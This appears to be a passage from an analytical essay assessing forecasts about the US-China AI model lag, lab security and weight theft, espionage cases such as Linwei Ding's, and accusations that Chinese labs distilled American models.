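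The same data can support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how the lag is measured. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight with closed models from January to May 2026. This is close to comparing China with the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The paper counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin, which gave an average lag of four months. When the open model had to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 ECI points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year.

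The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at its release and nearly twice the size of V4-Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Sol came out one week before K3, and Fable 5 came out five weeks before it.

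Independent rankings seemed to support this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K3 third on its main index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, ranked it first at building the visible parts of websites. According to The Decoder, it was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 placed above Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less.

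After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead "gone". Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The paper's owner, Alibaba, released a new model at about the same time as K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

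Harder tests gave different results within days. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. K3 scored below even GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of K3's hacking by the British and American institutes. In one test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, but K3 never did. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven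 for the strongest models. K3 was still a real advance over GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, which had reached only step 11.

The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind American models, with a median guess of six. Moonshot has since released K3's weights and a technical report. The model's license allows most uses but requires some companies that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed.

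| Models compared | Estimate by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best of each country, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch AI's index | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 months |

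### Why the estimates differ

The last two rows of the table are for the same model on the same day, so the difference can only come from the choice of tests. Tests of AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. Moonshot's own selection was also narrow. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, long documents or serious mathematics.

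Developers can also train their models for public tests, either deliberately or by accident because the questions have spread across the internet. They can't do this for PortBench, a test CAISI has never published, which asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The scores below, in percent, are from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale.

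| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (public, hacking) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

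GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. It is no better than V4-Pro on PortBench, despite being about two months newer. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Training for public tests can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese models also do badly on the hacking test, which is public. Both PortBench and the hacking test involve long chains of steps in which one early mistake can spoil the rest, and Chinese models seem to be weaker at this kind of work. Their developers may also have put less effort into hacking. Z.ai and Moonshot reported no hacking results of their own.

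Cost also complicates the comparison. According to thezvi, Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol use in similar tests. A 40% lower price per token therefore may not make a task cheaper. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on the cost of tasks that both solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

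For routine work the saving can be much larger. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites the cofounder of Larridin, a measurement firm, as saying that in the companies it tracks, Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. A company with a fixed budget and ordinary tasks may see no lag. The scenarios are about AI that speeds up AI research and helps states attack each other's networks, so the results on hard software and hacking tasks are more relevant to them.

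### Three percent in October, nine months in November

In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at about 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The fall to 3% followed the release of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The scores probably come from LiveBench, a public ranking in which Chinese models took two places in June.

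The nine-month figure comes from the headline of Ahmed's late-November article for Tom's Hardware. It is an upper limit on how far Chinese models may fall behind in the future, so it doesn't contradict a small gap in October.

Even for the same date, a percentage and a number of months can't be compared directly, because the percentage gap between two models a fixed number of months apart depends on how hard the test is. CAISI places GPT-5.5 460 points above V4-Pro on its ability scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4-Pro's odds. On a test where V4-Pro solves half the tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy test where V4-Pro solves 97%, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.8%, a gap of less than 3 percentage points.

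Percentages of Arena ratings are even less informative. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, based on Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026). The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink all the percentage gaps even though no model had changed. K3's rating for websites was 1,679 and Fable 5's was 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, that 2.9% lead means that people prefer K3's version about 57% of the time.

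Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast the best American score is rising on the same test. A 3% gap is a one-month lag if American models improve by 3% a month, but a one-year lag if they improve by 3% a year. Scores rise slowly on tests that models have almost mastered, so a small gap there can mean a long lag.

China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who thinks the gap was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months. The first figure looks too high, because Epoch AI has found no gap longer than 14 months since 2023. The second is possible for everyday tasks but is well below every mid-2026 estimate that combines a broad range of tests.

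### American models that nobody outside has seen

Mythos Preview shows roughly how much unreleased models affect the lag. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, compared with 155.5 for K3. By that estimate, Anthropic was using a clearly better model almost five months before Moonshot released K3.

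If OpenAI also used GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro internally for six weeks before release, K3's lag grows from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.8–6.7. But Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag. scaling01 suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month. If so, K3 was 5.4 to 6.3 months behind.

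### When a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview

Several forecasts use Mythos Preview as the target. scaling01 extrapolated the trends of July 2026, and Sentinel, a group of forecasters, made its estimate in April.

| Forecast | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's trend | December 23, 2026 | November 2026–February 2027 |
| Z.ai's trend | December 31, 2026 | October 2026–April 2027 |
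| Trend of all leading Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | December 2026–June 2027 |
| Sentinel, for an open model | December 15, 2026 | May 2026–May 2028 |

Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model will reach an ECI of 160, about the level of Fable 5, by March 2027. This higher probability is consistent with its earlier forecast because the date is later. In a discussion of the two forecasts, one participant said a chip shortage could stop the trend.

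All four central dates are still to come. If they are right, China will match Mythos Preview 8 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it, a longer lag than any backward-looking estimate for K3. The lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier American models, and backward-looking estimates don't count how far ahead the leader has moved. A Chinese model could also top a popular ranking much sooner. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that one would take first place on Arena's main ranking, but by the summer Chinese models had only reached the top five.

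### Did the six-month claim hold?

CAISI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by six months in June 2026. K3, released a month later, was four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index, depending on the method and on how one treats unreleased models. Only Artificial Analysis's index shows a lag far below six months, and it gives most of its weight to the kinds of tasks on which Chinese models do best. The measured lag is shorter than the 8 to 12 months implied by the two countries' shares of compute, perhaps partly because of copying.

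But the claim was about one company, DeepCent, and no single Chinese lab has held its leading position. The best Chinese model came from DeepSeek in April, Z.ai in June and Moonshot in July, so a government trying to back the leader would have had to switch labs twice in three months.

*AI 2027* also depicts China falling behind on algorithms by mid-2026, and the evidence on whether the gap is widening is mixed. CAISI's estimates of the gap fell from eight months to six between April and June, and the British institute's range for open models has also fallen since early 2025. But Edwards and Emberson found open models slightly further behind in 2026 than the three-month average of earlier years. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic has been improving by 18 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included, compared with 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Z.ai.

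Even if the lag stayed constant, the absolute difference in ability would grow. According to scaling01, the length of the programming tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks almost three times as long. When models could handle ten-minute tasks, a six-month lead meant handling half-hour tasks instead. Once the trailing model can handle tasks that take a full working day, the leader can handle tasks that take nearly three days.

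## Theft of model weights and trade secrets

China steals from American labs in both scenarios, but it steals different things. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs", by which he meant algorithmic secrets, to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months. He thought stealing weights mattered little at that point, because GPT-4 would not help China much without the methods used to build it.

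*AI 2027* predicts thefts of both trade secrets and model weights. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and regularly steal algorithmic secrets and sometimes code. By mid-2026 Chinese leaders also want the weights, but they expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. They consider stealing the current model, Agent-1, but wait and steal its successor, Agent-2, in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the theft as it happens and tells the White House, which orders cyberattacks in return. The date predicted for the weight theft has not yet arrived.

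### What each theft is worth

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model at once. RAND (2024) notes that the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the chips to run it.

But a stolen model doesn't improve. Suppose a Chinese lab trails by six months, steals the best American model and learns nothing from it. Six months later, the lab will have built an equally good model on its own, and American labs will be six months ahead again. In *AI 2027*, a stolen copy becomes outdated even faster because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day.

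Stolen weights are worth more if the model can do AI research. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1's weights would let China speed up its research by nearly 50%. This matches Agent-1's effect at OpenBrain, which makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with the model as it would in a week and a half without it. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% would speed up overall progress by 25%, adding three months of progress a year. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which would double the overall pace, so Chinese leaders have a good reason to wait and steal Agent-2 instead. These figures assume that China has enough chips to run many copies of the model.

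Algorithmic secrets stay useful longer than model weights, because a better training method gets more out of every chip a lab owns and also works for its next models. By the lag formula, secrets that triple each chip's output are worth almost six months. They lose their value once others publish or rediscover them. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worried most about methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which he expected to get labs past the "data wall", the point where they run out of useful training text. He thought China would be stuck there without them.

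Secrets are also much harder to protect than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on theft, compares leaks of one kilobyte a month, less than 200 words of English, with the two terabytes a thief would have to copy to steal a model's weights. It gives the ratio as about a million, but by these figures it is two billion. About 1,000 people at a leading lab had broad access to its secrets, and many could probably reproduce them from memory.

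### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks security by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
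| SL4 | Intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest security level, impossible to achieve for the time being, and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Work on SL5 has since begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision of requirements for data centers.

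In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Neither level is meant to stop a state, so the theft's success in February 2027 follows from the security forecast. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for weights in December 2024, and Google possibly at SL3. He expected the leading lab to reach SL4 only in response to the theft. He thought that even a fairly amateur attempt to steal secrets might succeed in early 2025, and that labs would remain unable to stop a million-dollar effort through 2026.

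### How secure the labs are

Labs don't publish their security level on RAND's scale, and they have good reason to keep the details of their defenses private, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting to a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which discusses the hacking skills of models like Mythos Preview, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. Both estimates fit the scenario's forecast for 2026, but neither is specifically about algorithmic secrets.

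The companies do describe some of their security measures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try.

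Most of these measures target insiders, the area where SL3 differs most from SL2. Protecting secrets from a state would take much more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to secrets. Its top priority is dividing up knowledge so that few people ever hold a complete insight. Against the most capable states, labs might also need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare. They would also slow research, and a lab would lose ground if its American rivals didn't adopt them too.

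### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

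While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

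Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, and the FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require intent to benefit a foreign government, but upheld the theft counts. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the proof of collusion with the Chinese government insufficient.

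On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing.

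In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions therefore don't contradict the judge's ruling on the Chinese government's role.

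Aschenbrenner called Ding's arrest "probably just the tip of the iceberg". The case shows that an engineer could take many AI secrets from Google, which had some of the best security in the industry, and keep them for months. But it can't count toward Aschenbrenner's prediction of a leak between June 2024 and June 2026, because Ding copied the files before then and prosecutors failed to prove the connection to the Chinese state that the prediction requires.

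### Other cases

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, nine days later. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people often discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room, and the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations. They have not charged him with espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted for anyone else, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

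OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it, which is a sign of fairly good security. But if the charges are true, an employee who had worked there for more than a year was able to plant it in one of the company's most sensitive rooms. The case has no known link to China.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the public or the FBI.

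RAND counts one or possibly two permanent leaks of weights from models that were then among the best: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both sets of weights circulated openly online, and a spy agency would have had no reason to arrange that.

No company or government had disclosed a theft of a frontier model's weights by a state as of early December 2026.

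### What silence shows

The lack of a disclosed theft is not strong evidence that none has occurred, because thefts often don't come to light. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intrusions also last for years before the victim discovers them. A company that discovers a breach may still keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for over a year.

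Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen frontier weights by now. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of public reports should lower the estimate to about 4%. If the chance were only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. RAND's interviews suggest that the second case is closer to the truth.

The same problem will affect the verdict on *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft and both could keep it secret. If no theft has been reported by March 2027, the prediction will probably have to be marked as impossible to check.

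The leading Chinese labs' public models are probably not built on recently stolen American weights. Their performance provides some independent evidence for this. If a lab released a stolen model, or one closely based on it, that model should suddenly match the American original on everything, including private tests and skills the lab had never worked on. The Chinese models of 2026 instead trail American models by months overall and do especially badly on CAISI's private software test and on difficult hacking tasks.

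This evidence could miss some thefts. A state that stole a model might use it only for its own hacking or research, so nothing would appear in a public release. A lab could also train its own model on a stolen model's answers, and the result would look much like distillation through an ordinary account. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that such distillation is the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. If they are right, Chinese labs have a cheaper and less risky way to get much of what they would gain by stealing weights.

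Stolen secrets are even harder to recognize. Reinforcement learning was one of the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner expected to leak, and DeepSeek published a working method four months after OpenAI showed what such training could do, well within the period he predicted. But every lab already knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's method was simple enough for a good team to find on its own. DeepSeek had also published original methods before. Independent discovery seems at least as likely as a leak, but a published paper can't show where the idea came from.

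### Are the labs already penetrated?

Some people are convinced that China has already penetrated the American AI labs. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that the labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting nightly downloads of their research and code. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of research into how the US could secure a national AI project, calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". The argument is mostly that Chinese intelligence agencies are highly capable, the secrets are extremely valuable, and the labs' defenses were designed for ordinary criminals.

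Whether this is plausible depends on what "penetrated" means, but it is quite likely if one informant is enough. Dean assumed that 0.5% of the employees with access to the most valuable secrets were leaking them in 2024, based loosely on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project, and that this would peak at 1% in 2026. With about 1,000 such employees at first and 2,000 later, that makes five leakers and then about 20. Even if each employee had only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, independently of the others, a lab with 2,000 such employees would have an 86% chance of at least one leaker.

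No public evidence supports the much stronger claim that everything is downloaded nightly. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make its most extreme efforts. He also pointed out that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, so leaks are not inevitable.

China's lag can't settle the dispute over secrets either. It is shorter than the two countries' shares of compute would suggest. Constant leaks could explain this, but so could Chinese labs doing good research and copying American models by training on their outputs.

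## Distillation and open-weight release

American labs can lose their advantage even if nobody steals their files. Competitors can distill a model by training their own on its outputs, and developers can publish their own weights. Neither scenario covered these routes in much detail.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner called the open models of mid-2024 "pretty good", but he attributed this to the years when labs still published their methods. The leading labs had since stopped publishing them, so he expected "far more divergence ahead" within a couple of years, including "between the proprietary frontier and open source models". He also expected a few American labs to be far ahead, unless their secrets leaked. In that chapter he worried about spies, party conversations and poached employees, but he didn't consider customers who copy a model by training another on its outputs.

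In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors have caught up with Agent-0 by early 2026, and one of the models that equal or beat it is open-weight. OpenBrain then brings out the better Agent-1. The only distillation in the scenario is OpenBrain's, of its own models. From January 2027 OpenBrain withholds its best models from release, so outsiders can't distill them and China has to steal the weights. Soon after the scenario came out, a critic complained in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* that it never mentions open models. The critic missed the one that catches up with Agent-0, but was right that open models play almost no part in the plot.

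### How distillation works

In distillation, a weaker model, the student, learns from the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer writes or collects questions in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. Answers that include the reasoning are the most valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024.

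The developer then filters the answers, discarding examples that are wrong, repetitive or very easy. A program can check mathematical results and run code against tests, and another model can grade the rest.

Finally, the developer trains the student to reproduce what is left, one token at a time. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer with tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, training reduces

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁)

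where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. The student therefore changes most where it would have written something different.

A lab that distills its own model can also train on the probabilities the original model gave to every other possible token, which contain more information than the text alone. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

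The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The student is limited by how well the teacher judges answers, and judging answers is often easier than writing them. The student could therefore in principle surpass its teacher, which is harder if it only imitates the teacher's answers.

### What the student learns

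In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek tested distillation by training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Alibaba model a long course of reinforcement learning, the training used much more compute and the model scored only 47%. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

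A student model may need very few examples if they are good. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning generated by one of Google's models, and picked 1,000 for difficulty, quality and variety. Training on those 1,000 raised a model's AIME score from 27% to 50%. Training on a random 1,000 gave 37%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53%. AIME has only 30 problems, so 50% and 53% differ by a single problem.

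Such large gains from so little data suggest that the student model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned how to use it. Weak students gain less. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short explanations than from a strong model's long reasoning.

Distillation is poor at transferring abilities that the teacher model's answers don't cover. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but hardly improved on tasks that were rare in the training data. The Chinese models of 2026 similarly do well on common tasks and badly on CAISI's private software test. But training for public tests would produce the same pattern,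 so this doesn't prove distillation.

### The accusations

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025, nine days after R1's release, that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 it sent the House committee on China a memo about the problem. Yusuf Mahmood cited the memo in testimony to the committee in April.

Anthropic gave figures. On February 23, 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It added Alibaba in June, with almost 25,000 more accounts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, collected the numbers in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*:

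| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

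Alibaba's total covers only April 22 to June 5, an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic said it identified the first three companies from network addresses and data attached to the requests, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

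The US government took up the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar, *‘Extraction and distillation’*). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3.

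In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*).

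### Replies and doubts

When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek responded to the distillation allegation by telling reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contain text generated by other companies' models.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation about K3 by writing that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). By other accounts, Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3. Even 15 days would be enough to distill Fable 5 into a nearly finished model. The chip-hours DeepSeek used to turn V3's base model into R1 amount to about three days on the 2,048 chips it used for V3. Xian's argument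 therefore rules out only that Moonshot built K3 from scratch from Fable 5's answers, which would be impossible in any case.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Several AI experts quoted by Shen objected to the word "stealing", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The article quoting them appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the accused companies. The American complaint is stronger where it concerns fraud and broken terms of service.

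Chinese labs probably distilled American models. Anthropic's account is detailed, and two American labs and three agencies agree with it. But Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for tighter chip controls. The agencies' advisory also has inconsistent dates. It names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates would still be wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI released that model's weights publicly.

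### How much did it help?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit, since 1,000 well-chosen examples can matter more than a million poor ones. But it does show that distillation takes little money or compute. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain about 58 billion tokens. At $15 per million, the price of Anthropic's mid-sized models in 2025, those tokens would cost about $860,000. Training a model of V3's size on them would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute for V3's main training. Agent tasks can produce much longer answers, so the real figures could be several times higher.

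Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and therefore supports the case for export controls. By this estimate, the distillation step itself needs few chips. Nearly all of the compute goes to training the strong base model that a lab needs first. Export controls can still hold back a lab that distills, but mostly by limiting its base model.

The public evidence doesn't support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' AI development. Chinese labs have developed original methods, and Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that they had made the calculation of attention, which relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times less complex. The timing doesn't fit the claim well either. According to SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index fell from roughly 26 points in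 September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the distillation that the companies and agencies have dated came after the gap had mostly closed. Chinese labs may have distilled earlier unnoticed, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. SCSP cautions that convergence does not show what caused it.

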